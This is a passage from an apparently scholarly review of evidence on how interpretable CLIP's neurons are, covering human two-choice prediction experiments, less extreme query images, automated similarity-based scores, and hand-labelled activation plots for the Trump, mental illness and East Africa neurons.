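Colin and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing CLIP neurons. They studied features that a sparse autoencoder found in CLIP ViT-B/16 and five other transformers, and they analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in those photographs. In one task, they clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible spot, the median score was 79.7 for CLIP and 86.0 for a transformer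 of the same size trained on labelled images.

People can therefore learn something useful about CLIP's features from such pictures. But every participant saw all three kinds of evidence together, so we can't tell from the scores whether the synthetic image helped. The feature was also important to the classification of the new photographs, and participants only had to say where it was, so the experiment did not test how well they could recognize images that leave it inactive.

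### What the advantage of photographs proves

The InceptionV1 experiments support using top exemplars rather than visualizations made with the 2017 method to predict which photographs will excite a unit most, when a person can look at only one kind of picture. This may not hold for the newer visualizations, which none of the studies compared with photographs.

Although exemplars do better than visualizations, they may still be a poor guide to selectivity. The two hypothetical lighthouse neurons from the worked example have the same 200 strongest images, 190 of which show a lighthouse. Suppose the strong query image comes from those 200 and the weak one never shows a lighthouse. A participant who picks the lighthouse, and guesses when there isn't one, will be right 97.5% of the time for both neurons. Yet 81% of neuron B's mid-range images show a lighthouse, compared with only 2% of neuron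 A's. The two-choice task with extreme query images cannot distinguish the neurons, so a high score is compatible with very low precision outside the strongest activations. It is also compatible with low recall, because participants never see images that show the concept but fail to excite the neuron.

Photographs also have an advantage unrelated to explaining the unit. The strong references and the strong query image come from the same strongly activating end of the same dataset, so a participant can sometimes succeed by noticing that they look alike. Borowski and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that such explanations are meant to predict responses to natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for prediction, but a participant who matches images by general likeness may not know which shared property excites the unit, and the occlusion experiment suggests that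 people often don't.

### Why the results do not settle the case for CLIP's faceted images

No study described here used faceted feature visualization. Most of the networks in these studies learned only to classify ImageNet pictures. Colin and colleagues included CLIP, but they showed participants MACO images of sparse-autoencoder features rather than the face or text facets of a neuron.

The theme changes what a participant can infer. Ordinary visualizations of a CLIP neuron may mix its facets into nonsense, so faceted images could be more helpful than the 2017 method was for InceptionV1. They could also be more misleading, because a participant who sees nine face facets may conclude that the neuron responds to faces in general, when the faces may come from the probe.

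The query images in the two-choice task were also unsuitable for testing multimodal neurons because they were all ImageNet photographs. The CLIP neurons were remarkable because they responded to both pictures of a concept and its printed name, but no experiment tested whether someone who had seen pictures of spiders could predict a neuron's response to the printed word "spider".

A direct test could use the same two-choice task. Participants would see face facets for a neuron and choose between two photographs of faces, so the theme alone would not reveal the answer. Other groups would instead see photographs, face facets from a different neuron, or nothing. If a neuron's own facets helped no more than another neuron's, the faces would reflect the probe rather than the neuron. In a further round, participants who had seen only the face facets could choose between two printed words.

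## How well people predict CLIP units when the images are less extreme

The experiments on InceptionV1 left open how well people can predict CLIP's units, and whether they can still predict a unit when the images activate it less strongly than its top images do. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) investigated both questions in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They used the two-choice task to compare nine networks, including two CLIP models, then repeated the task for one of the CLIP models with less extreme query images.

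### The nine-network study

The researchers wanted to know whether larger networks and datasets make single units easier to understand. There was reason to expect this, because a larger network has room to give each feature its own unit, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included a ResNet-50 and a transformer, ViT-B, both trained on about a million ImageNet pictures, and CLIP versions of both, which the researchers describe as trained on 400 million pictures.

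For each network, they picked 84 units, each time choosing a random layer and then a random unit in it. The whole study covers 767 units. As in the InceptionV1 experiments, each trial showed two query photographs and 18 reference images, nine that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. At least 63 people per network each completed 40 trials, which gave about 30 answers for every unit.

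The participants were online workers. Of their 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks, which excluded people who rushed or failed obvious test questions. Another 10,570 failed only because the worker had taken part before. The scores therefore come from attentive people who understood the task. The researchers released the responses as a public dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

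### Which CLIP models they tested

The 2021 claim concerns OpenAI's CLIP models, but other groups have trained their own versions. Zimmermann and colleagues write that both of their CLIP models were trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures, and they cite OpenCLIP, a library that distributes CLIP weights from several sources. Their description of the training data is plausible for the transformer but probably wrong for the ResNet. ITRA's *Load Pretrained Multi-modal Weights* lists OpenCLIP's weights, including LAION versions of the transformer ViT-B/32. For the ResNet-50, it lists only OpenAI's weights and versions trained on two much smaller collections, of about 15 million and 12 million pictures.

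The CLIP ResNet-50 was most likely OpenAI's, since OpenAI also trained on 400 million images. If so, it is a smaller model in the same family as RN50x4, where Goh and colleagues found the Spider-Man neuron. They reported similar neurons in every CLIP model they examined, so the results should be relevant to their claim, although nobody has matched the tested units to the ones they labelled.

### No easier than older networks

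With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, including both CLIP models. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. Training on 400 times as many pictures did not make CLIP's units noticeably more predictable on average.

Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that CLIP's units are harder to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues planned the study to detect gaps of about ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. It could have missed a difference of a few points in either direction between CLIP and an older network.

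Visualizations helped less than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tested them. These included the CLIP ResNet-50 but neither transformer, because they found no visualization method for transformers that they could justify. A later paper, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), plots the scores with visualizations between roughly 55% and 75%. The CLIP ResNet-50 did significantly worse than a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, misleading changes to its input.

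How the researchers made these visualizations may have lowered the scores. For each unit, they gave the term that rewards variety the largest weight that still let the pictures activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph did. A strong variety term can add stray details, and it also lowers the activation, which may make the pictures harder to recognize. The scores therefore don't fairly measure the best visualizations someone could make for CLIP, and the study did not include faceted ones.

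A clear set of top exemplars for a CLIP unit gives little reason to expect that its visualization will also be helpful. In InceptionV1, units that people predicted well from photographs also tended to be predicted well from visualizations, with a rank correlation of 0.37. In the CLIP ResNet-50, the correlation was only 0.11 and not significant. Scores based on about 30 answers are noisy, which weakens any correlation, but InceptionV1's scores had the same problem.

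Participants were also poor judges of when a visualization had helped them. Their confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones in almost all the networks when they saw photographs, but in two networks at most when they saw visualizations.

### CLIP's later layers

The average across a whole network can hide differences between its layers. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged people's scores with photographs for each sampled layer, then calculated the rank correlation between those averages and the layers' positions in the network. A correlation of 1 would mean that every later layer was easier to predict than the one before it, and 0 would mean no trend.

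| Network | Correlation between layer position and people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39 |
| ViT-B | 0.26 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.64 |

Of the nine networks, only the two CLIP models had a significant trend. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and earlier layers harder.

This matters for the 2021 claim because Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer. The score of about 80% is an average over the whole network, including early layers, which aren't expected to have units for concepts like Spider-Man. If the trend continues to the last layer, people would probably score above that average on the neurons Goh and colleagues described.

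The size of the difference is unclear because a rank correlation does not measure it. The sample from the end of the network was also small. A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each with three convolutions, three normalization layers and an output, so 84 units drawn the way the researchers drew them would include, on average, about five from the last block and fewer than one from its output.

The evidence that the trend exists within CLIP is also stronger than the evidence that it is special to CLIP. The sampling procedure would typically cover about 60 of a ResNet-50's layers, and a gap between correlations of 0.16 and 0.39 could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size. An automated measure that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied to 835 networks suggests that later layers are generally easier, but the scores fell again in the last tenth of the network. If CLIP follows the same pattern,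 its final layer may not be its easiest.

### Less extreme query images

In the main comparison, the query images were almost as extreme as the references. For each unit, the researchers ranked the roughly 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set by activation. They took the strong references from the top 180 and the strong query images from the next 20. They chose the weak images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

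They then repeated the experiment for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50 with harder query images. The strongly activating images now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating ones were also less extreme. The reference images still came from the ends of the range, so participants had the same information about the unit as before.

Accuracy with photographs fell sharply in both networks at the 99th percentile and fell further at the harder levels. Zimmermann and colleagues plot these scores but don't give the percentages. They conclude that people have a quite limited understanding of a unit's overall behaviour, even when they can predict its response to extreme images.

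They describe the change from the easiest level to the 99th percentile as small, which is true in the sense that an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the dataset does. But about 12,800 images rank above that point, so the strong query image moved from about 190th place to about 12,800th. A page of top exemplars shows only images ranked above the 99th percentile.

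With visualizations as references, accuracy fell almost to chance on less extreme photographs, although visualizations had helped people a little with extreme ones. The researchers tested this only on the ordinary ResNet-50, not on CLIP. They are also inconsistent about how much less extreme the photographs were. The text gives the 99th percentile, the smallest increase in difficulty, but the chart labels the condition "hard", which elsewhere means the 95th.

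Part of the decline may come from the weak query images, because a weak image is harder to rule out when it is closer to the middle of the range. Both query images changed together, so the experiment does not show how much of the decline comes from each.

Nearly all units became harder to predict when the images were less extreme, but a unit's score on the easiest task, which used the most extreme images, was a poor guide to how far its score would fall. Choosing neurons because their top exemplars look coherent, as a researcher might when compiling a gallery, is therefore not a reliable way to find neurons that people understand across their activation range.

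This finding has some statistical limits. A unit with a score near 100% has more room to fall than one near 50%, and some of the highest scores will be partly luck because each unit's score is based on only 30 answers. The researchers also mistakenly used partly different units at different levels, with only 63 in common. When they repeated the analysis with those 63, accuracy still declined rapidly.

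### Do the harder images test the same behaviour?

One could object that the harder task is unfair, because a unit might respond very strongly to one kind of image and moderately to another. The references, taken from the top, would then show the first kind, and the query images, taken from the 95th percentile, would show the second. Even someone who understood the references perfectly would have to guess.

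Zimmermann and colleagues reply that if this were so, the distribution of activations should have separate peaks. They plotted it for 15 randomly chosen units and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. They therefore expect the units to behave in much the same way on the harder query images as on the extreme ones.

The reply has weaknesses. The 15 units came from InceptionV1, which was not one of the two networks in the difficulty experiment. A smooth curve can also contain several kinds of image if their activations overlap. CLIP's Africa neuron, for instance, responds to different content at different levels of activation. And a bump at the high end of the curve would be hard to see if it came from a group as small as one ImageNet class, which has about 1,300 training images, or 0.1% of the total.

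Rare concepts are a more basic problem for the test. A perfect detector would rank every image of its concept above every other image, so whether the strong query image showed the concept would depend only on how common the concept is.

| Share of images that show the concept | Shown at the 99th percentile? | Shown at the 95th? | Shown at the 85th? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No | No | No |
| 2% | Yes | No | No |
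| 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Monarch butterflies make up about 0.1% of ImageNet, so participants would score near chance at the 99th percentile even if a unit detected monarchs perfectly. They would have learned correctly what the unit detects, but neither query image would contain a monarch. Near-chance accuracy at this level is therefore compatible with perfect precision and recall for a rare concept. It is more worrying for a unit that supposedly detects something common, such as grass or a particular colour, because many images at this level should still show it.

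The difficulty experiment is better evidence about prediction than about selectivity. It shows that people who have seen a unit's strongest images often cannot tell which of two less extreme images activates it more. If the network uses those weaker activations, a label based on the top images leaves out part of what the unit does. But the experiment cannot show whether a unit cleanly detects something rare or has no consistent meaning below its top images. To find out, researchers have to look at what the images at each activation level show.

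### Using ImageNet to test concept neurons

As in the earlier experiments, all the photographs came from ImageNet, which has few pictures of celebrities or written words. The test therefore largely leaves out the concepts that many CLIP neurons are reported to respond to.

This could affect the scores in either direction. ImageNet contains many spiders, so the Spider-Man neuron's top exemplars might all show spiders. People would then predict its responses to other ImageNet pictures very well and conclude that it detects spiders, without learning that it also responds to Spider-Man and the printed word "spider". ImageNet has few or no pictures of Donald Trump, so the top exemplars for a Trump neuron would mostly show related things, perhaps men in suits or flags. Participants might find no common theme in them even if the neuron were highly selective for Trump.

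A score of about 80% therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim that CLIP has multimodal neurons. It does count against the broader impression, which the 2021 gallery might give, that CLIP's units in general are unusually easy to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues also assume that networks store features in single units, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. If it is, CLIP could be easier to understand through combinations of units.

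### An automated measure

Tests with people are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program, which they calibrated and checked using the human answers.

The program solves the same two-choice task by comparing images. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two pictures look to people. For each query image, it computes the average similarity to the strong references and subtracts the average similarity to the weak ones. Let Δ₊ be the result for the strong query image and Δ₋ the result for the weak one. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

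p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that sets how confident the program is. For example, suppose the strong query image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ is 0.3. If the weak query image scores 0.35 and 0.45, Δ₋ is −0.1. With α at 5, p is σ(2), or about 0.88. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

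The researchers set α using 5% of the units people had judged. Across all the judged units, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human answers. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in InceptionV1 and in a ResNet-50, and tested them on 236 people. People did much better on the units the program had rated easy.

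The program measures only how alike images look, yet it predicts which units people find easy. This is another reason to suspect that people solve the task partly by judging overall similarity. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour.

Among the nine networks, the original study's CLIP ResNet-50 ranks second on this measure, behind InceptionV1, and its CLIP ViT-B/32 ranks last. So CLIP's training alone does not make units easy or hard to predict, and the type of network may matter more. The program covers every unit in the layers it analyses, so these rankings do not depend on which 84 units the researchers sampled. But they do depend on the program's results matching people's judgments of CLIP units, and the paper's examples of large errors include a unit from each of the two CLIP models, one rated too easy and the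 other too hard.

The researchers also ran the program with query images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles. The networks' average scores were all below about 80%, compared with 80% to 91% for the most extreme images. Among the original nine networks, the CLIP ResNet-50 again came second and the CLIP transformer second to last. These results extend the finding of a decline to hundreds of networks, though the problem with rare concepts applies here too.

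Using sparse autoencoders to find combinations of units had mixed effects on the program's scores. In one ResNet-50 layer, they raised the average score from 0.854 to as much as 0.922, but they made little difference in an InceptionV1 layer that already scored 0.912. Neither test involved CLIP, and no one appears to have repeated the percentile experiment with human participants on a CLIP model since 2023.

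## Hand-labelled images across the full range of CLIP neurons

The percentile experiment left open whether a CLIP unit has any consistent meaning below the images that activate it most strongly. In 2021, Goh and colleagues had already examined images at every level of activation for three neurons. They write that researchers should look at images that make a neuron fire weakly, almost make it fire or strongly inhibit it, as well as those that make it fire most. They consider this especially important for abstract neurons, since weak activations can reveal associated subjects.

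### How the plots work

Nick Cammarata made the plots with a method he had applied a year earlier to a curve-detecting neuron in InceptionV1. The images came from a validation set with the same kind of content as CLIP's training data. The team divided the range between each CLIP neuron's lowest and highest activations into bins of equal width and collected a fixed number of images for each bin. Images with activations near zero are plentiful, but the team had to check millions of images to fill the bins at the two ends.

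Cammarata then drew up categories, based partly on what he noticed in the images and partly on what the team already believed about the neuron. He sorted every image into one of them without seeing its activation. The plot shows each category's share of the images in each bin, which estimates the probability that an image belongs to that category given how strongly it activates the neuron.

Top exemplars cover only the last of these bins. The images also include the public figures and printed words that ImageNet mostly lacks.

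Hiding the activations keeps them from influencing how a labeller judges an ambiguous image. But a labeller who knows which neuron is being studied can still guess that a portrait of Donald Trump activated it strongly. This hardly matters when the portrait is clear, but it could affect the labels for a vaguer category.

### The Trump neuron

Cammarata labelled about 650 images for the Trump neuron. More than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responds strongly to him in many settings, to caricatures and effigies of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. It fires more weakly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

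This is good evidence of high precision at the top of the range, and better than a page of exemplars because the sample was not limited to the images with the strongest activations. But "related to" Trump is broader than "showing" him, and presumably includes some pictures of his slogans and symbols. The sample was also fairly small. If, for example, 100 of the 650 images had activations above 30 standard deviations and 90 of them were related to Trump, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from about 83% to 94%.

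Sampling the same number of images from each bin may also make the precision estimate slightly too high. Images just above 30 standard deviations are much more common than images near the maximum, so they are underrepresented in the sample. If a smaller share of them show Trump, precision over all images above 30 is lower than in the sample.

### Clinical words and ordinary sadness

A second neuron responds most strongly to images of words about mental illness. These include negative states such as "depression" and "anxiety", words related to treatment such as "therapy" and "psychology", and insults such as "psycho". The neuron fires more weakly for drugs, faces that look sad or stressed, and the names of negative emotions. Goh and colleagues found that the low to middle part of its range represents common negative emotions like sadness.

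Someone who saw only the top exemplars would probably call this a mental illness neuron, as the team did. That name fits the strongest images, but a moderate activation does not necessarily indicate mental illness, because the picture may just show someone looking unhappy. The change is gradual, though, and a broader label such as "negative mental states" would cover most of the range. Here the top exemplars suggest the right subject but too narrow a description.

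### The East Africa neuron

RN50x4 has three neurons for parts of Africa, and Goh and colleagues studied the one they call the East Africa neuron more closely. The name is loose, since the word that activates the neuron most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. Cammarata labelled more than 400 images for this neuron.

The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national associations, including maps, television networks, mobile phone companies and the endings of web addresses. Medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. The researchers describe this as the first neuron they had studied closely with a distinct change of regime between medium and strong activations. The two regimes probably differ in their proportions of national and ethnic content, because the researchers also list people of African descent among the strongest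 stimuli.

They suggest that the neuron adds up evidence for a region. Almost every picture of a person contains some information about ethnicity, but this is only weak evidence of where the picture comes from. A flag is rare and much stronger evidence. The neuron would therefore respond moderately to many faces and strongly to a few flags. On this account, it has one function throughout its range, even though the images at each activation level look quite different.

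The explanation is plausible, but the plot does not test it. One test would use photographs of people of African descent in London or Chicago and photographs of East African streets without people. If the neuron mainly tracks the region, the street photographs should activate it too. Another test would add a flag to a portrait and check whether the activation rises by about as much as it does for the flag alone.

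A label based on this neuron's top exemplars can mislead, because they don't show what it responds to at moderate activations. The exemplars would mostly show flags and names, so "African countries" would seem a good label. A developer who then used moderate activations to find pictures of African countries would instead collect many pictures of people of African descent, wherever they live.

### What equal-width bins hide

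Strong activations are much rarer than the plots make them look. Goh and colleagues, crediting Brice Ménard, note that the tails of neurons' activations tend to be exponential. Each equal step up in activation therefore divides the number of images by about the same factor. *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (2024) reports similar tails in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They lengthened with depth and in deep layers became longer than exponential, though never as long as a power law, in which each further step divides the number by a smaller factor.

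The invented numbers below show how this affects a plot. They describe a neuron like the East Africa one, tested on about ten million images, where each bin has a tenth as many images as the one below it.

| Activation (standard deviations) | Images | Flags and country names | People | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 5 (5%) | 5 (5%) |
| 20 to 30 | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 450 (45%) | 50 (5%) |
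| 10 to 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 8,000 (80%) | 1,000 (10%) |

On a plot with equal-width bins, flags and names would fill half the area above 10 standard deviations, because their shares of the bins (90%, 50% and 10%) average 50%. But they make up only 1,590 of the 11,100 images in that range, or 14%, while people make up 76%. Both descriptions are correct, but only the percentages of images show what a user can expect when the neuron fires.

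Weighting each image in proportion to its activation changes this only a little. Cammarata had weighted images this way for the InceptionV1 curve neuron. If we use the middle of each bin as the activation of its images, the 100 strongest images in the table supply about 2% of the total activation and the 10,000 weakest supply 84%.

The table also shows how the content of the images can change across activation levels even when the distribution of activations is smooth. The total falls by exactly a factor of ten from each bin to the next, so a graph of it would have no bump or second peak. But the total combines a common kind of image, whose count falls quickly from bin to bin, and a rarer kind, whose count falls slowly. If the East Africa neuron's own distribution is as smooth as the general pattern of exponential tails suggests, the neuron is a counterexample to Zimmermann and colleagues'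 inference from smooth distributions to consistent behaviour.

Mid-range activations matter less if they have little effect on the rest of CLIP. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured how each neuron affects the model's output through later attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions. For each neuron, this effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. But 2% of ten million images is 200,000, far more than a page of exemplars or even the 11,100 images in the table.

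### Precision without recall

Goh and colleagues warn that the plots show precision but not recall. Most images have activations near zero, so if a neuron misses many pictures of a rare subject, those pictures are too few to notice among millions of others.

For the same invented neuron, ten million further images lie below 10 standard deviations, and 5,000 of them (0.05%) might show African flags or country names. The neuron would then miss 5,000 of 6,590 such images, for a recall of 24%. But if Cammarata labelled 50 images from that part of the range, there would be a 98% chance that none showed a flag or a name, and the plot would then look the same as if the neuron had missed nothing.

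He would have to label 20,000 images to expect ten flags or names from the low range. Collecting images by subject and then measuring their activations is more efficient than enlarging the sample, and the team did this for the Trump neuron.

### Photographs of named people

The researchers searched Google Images for photographs of eleven people "giving a speech at a microphone", including Trump, Pence, Bannon, Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Steve Jobs and Martin Luther King Jr. They removed by hand any picture that did not clearly show the person's face, then plotted the median activation and standard deviation for each person. Trump's photographs activated the neuron most, and those of associates such as Pence activated it less.

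This provides some of the missing evidence about recall, because the researchers chose the photographs without regard to their activations. If the median activation for photographs of Trump were 30 standard deviations, half of them would be above 30, so recall at that threshold would be 50% for photographs of this kind. A neuron that fired for only a few unusual pictures of Trump would have a low median, even if its top exemplars were striking.

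This only partly fixes the problem because clear photographs of a famous face are easy cases. They do not show how often the neuron fails to respond to drawings of Trump, his printed name or pictures in which he is small or turned away. Search engines also favour typical pictures, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample may not be representative.

Using the same search phrase for everyone keeps the setting similar, so a microphone or a stage is unlikely to explain the difference in activation between Trump and Jobs. But photographs of King are often black and white, and politicians appear in front of flags more often than business leaders do. Pence, an older white man who usually wears a dark suit, also looks more like Trump than most of the others do. The neuron's moderate activation for Pence might therefore reflect his appearance or surroundings as well as his political connection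 to Trump.

### Interpretable negative activations

Goh and colleagues recorded activations before the step that replaces negative values with zero. Cammarata found that images producing strongly negative activations often share a recognizable theme too.

The mental illness neuron's most negative images show exercise, sports and music events, and many of its other negative images show pets or travel. These subjects are roughly the opposite of distress. The Trump neuron's most negative images include musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, civil rights activists and rainbow flags.

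The result on civil rights and rainbow flags at first rested on only four images, so the researchers searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten pictures for each phrase before measuring any activations. These pictures reliably produced activations between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of King, consistently reached −4 or lower, while a picture of several Black teenagers with raised fists reached only −2.5. Twenty pictures are not many, but the team formed the hypothesis on one set of images and confirmed it on another, so this is one of the better-tested findings in the article.

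The explanations are weaker than the observations. Goh and colleagues suggest that neurons tend to be most inhibited by their opposite, in a very abstract sense, but *Fortnite* is not an obvious opposite of Trump. The East Africa neuron's most negative images often show weapons, such as handguns and military vehicles, and the researchers speculate that CLIP learned this because Ghana ranks as more peaceful than most African countries. They don't test this idea, and it is easy to think of a similar explanation for almost any result.

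It is also unclear how much these negative values affect CLIP's later computation. The network turns every negative value into zero, so an image at −6 and an image at −2 have the same effect on later layers. Inhibition could still matter when an image contains both content that excites the neuron and content that inhibits it. For example, a rainbow flag next to Trump might lower the neuron's activation in response to his face. The team did not report testing this.

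Cammarata still treats the two ends of a neuron's range, or "poles", as separate things to explain. In his October 2026 essay, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He calls the audit preliminary, and Qwen3-32B is a different kind of network from CLIP.

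### Is weak firing for associates a failure of selectivity?

Goh and colleagues compare the neurons they study to topics, and describe a person neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. OpenAI likewise writes that the highest layers of CLIP organize images as "a loose semantic collection of ideas". On this reading, the Trump neuron's weaker response to Pence is expected. It would count against a claim that the neuron responds only to Trump, but Goh and colleagues do not make that claim.

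The two descriptions are compatible if each specifies the level of activation it applies to. Above 30 standard deviations, the neuron is highly selective for things related to Trump. At lower levels, it is at best selective for a wider group of people and subjects related to him. An activation of 35 standard deviations is good evidence that an image relates to Trump, while an activation of 10 might come from Pence, a political rally or something else.

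*Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* reports that human neurons that respond to two associated people respond to both with similar strength and timing, so nobody could tell from one such neuron which person the patient was seeing. These double responses are uncommon. If a neuron responds to one person, the chance that it also responds to a particular close associate is about 4%, compared with less than 1% for an unrelated person. CLIP's Trump neuron seems to respond to associates more readily than human neurons do, but the strength of its response carries more information about which person is shown.

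The topic reading's weakness is that it can fit almost any result. Goh and colleagues write that the Trump neuron's responses match an informal intuition about how closely people are associated. But most public figures have some connection to each other, and someone who sees a moderate activation can usually find one. Goh and colleagues also describe a Hitler neuron that responds to German food, and if an association that loose counts as part of the topic, it is hard to say what would not.

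Research on the brain offers a stricter approach. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) scored how closely concepts were associated, using scores from the patients themselves and a measure based on the web. They found that when a neuron responded to more than one concept, the concepts were typically related. The scores did not depend on the neurons, so the study could have found that the concepts were unrelated.

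Researchers could do the same with CLIP. People who had not seen any activations could rate how closely each of 100 public figures is associated with Trump, and other people could rate how much each one looks like him. If the association ratings predicted the neuron's activations after controlling for appearance, the topic reading would have real support. The present evidence from eleven people is consistent with that reading but is a weak test of it.

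### How far three neurons can take the argument

The team chose three neurons of particular interest from a layer of about 2,560. One was for the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model, so it may be unusually clean. Only one of the three had a distinct change of regime. Even in a random sample, one in three would be compatible with a true share from about 1% to 91%. The plots therefore show that top exemplars can misrepresent the mid-range of a CLIP neuron, but they provide almost no evidence of how often this happens.

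The categories are another limitation because the team's hypothesis helped to shape them, so a second meaning that nobody expected could end up scattered among the remaining images. The civil rights images show that the method can reveal something unexpected, but only if the labeller notices it. Cammarata, a member of the team, labelled more than 1,500 images for the three plots. A second labeller who didn't know the hypothesis could have shown how much the results depended on his judgement. This matters most for the East Africa neuron, where the labeller had to judge people's ethnicity from photographs. The researchers say they lacked the cultural knowledge to understand the differences between its two sister neurons.

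No one appears to have repeated the plots on CLIP with hand-labelled images since 2021. Later studies have covered many more neurons but used automated labels. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) generated explanations for 512 neurons in the last layer of a CLIP ResNet-50, using a million images from LAION-400M. In many cases it found the specific word that activated a neuron, and in others a subject, such as text about video games. This supports the 2021 report that such neurons respond to writing. But its threshold was the 100th highest activation, so the explanations cover only the top 0.01% of images. An explanation of a neuron like the East Africa one could therefore include the flags but miss the people.

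## Mid-range activations and whole-dataset scores in later studies

Cammarata's hand-labelled plots covered only three CLIP neurons. Later researchers used programs to label and score hundreds of neurons, mostly in networks other than CLIP. Some studied activations below the strongest ones, and others developed ways to score a label or a neuron on a whole dataset.

### Below the top images in other networks

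*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to label neurons in other networks. CLIP scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a test collection. For each neuron, the method then picks the word that best fits the images that activate the neuron most, giving less weight to words that fit every neuron's images.

The most accurate version uses only the top 100 images. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output units of a ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the names of the ImageNet classes. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, it labelled 95% of the units correctly. A simpler version, which compared the words with the activations of all the images, labelled only 16% correctly. Oikarinen and Weng think the simpler version gave too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. The more accurate labels therefore describe only what activates a neuron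 most strongly.

Oikarinen and Weng examined what the labels leave out by taking the neurons with the clearest labels in a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 and drawing random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things, only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours still fitted better than labels for objects as the range widened.

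They give examples but no counts, and these neurons probably do better than ordinary ones would. But part of the decline occurs because the concepts are rare, as they acknowledge. The percentile experiment had the same problem, and a percentile doesn't show how strong an activation is. The 300th of 50,000 ranked images might activate the neuron at half its maximum or hardly at all. If that image doesn't match the neuron's label, only a strong activation would suggest that the neuron responds to something else as well.

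In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small convolutional network to recognize a white square, oval or heart on a black background. In about 60% of the training pictures, they linked shape to position, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so they knew which association to look for. They then ranked test pictures by the activation of the output unit for "square".

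The top six pictures all showed large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. The researchers also randomly sampled six pictures with activations near zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. The unit probably adds up evidence from shape and position, much as Goh and colleagues suggested for CLIP's East Africa neuron. Near zero, a heart on the left can activate the unit as much as a square elsewhere.

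Six pictures are a small sample. If a third of the test pictures have the shape on the left, three other shapes would all appear there by chance about once in 27 samples. But O'Mahony and colleagues report the same pattern at other levels of bias. At the level described here, the bias slightly improved the network's accuracy on unbiased pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed it too. O'Mahony and colleagues later used mid-range images to retrain photograph classifiers to rely less on such shortcuts.

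A researcher has to choose which activations of CLIP's concept neurons to examine because these neurons, unlike output units, have no natural middle where the evidence for and against a class balances.

### Descriptions for more of the range

Giving a neuron several labels can describe more of its behaviour. An earlier method, Compositional Explanations, searches for a logical combination of concepts, such as "water OR river", that matches a neuron's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended this method by dividing a neuron's activations into clusters and searching for a combination for each cluster. A neuron like the East Africa one might get "flag OR map" for its strong activations and "person" for its moderate ones.

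A search through many combinations will always return a best one, even for a cluster of images with nothing in common. A description of mid-range activations should therefore be tested on images not used in the search, and it should do better on them than descriptions the same search finds for randomly chosen groups of images.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, instead describe a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts. For example, if a neuron had a weight of 6 for dogs and 2 for grass, its predicted activation would be 8 for a dog on a lawn, 6 for a dog indoors and 2 for an empty lawn. They evaluate a description by comparing its predictions for new images with the neuron's real activations. This tests the description across the whole range of activations, including on images that leave the neuron inactive.

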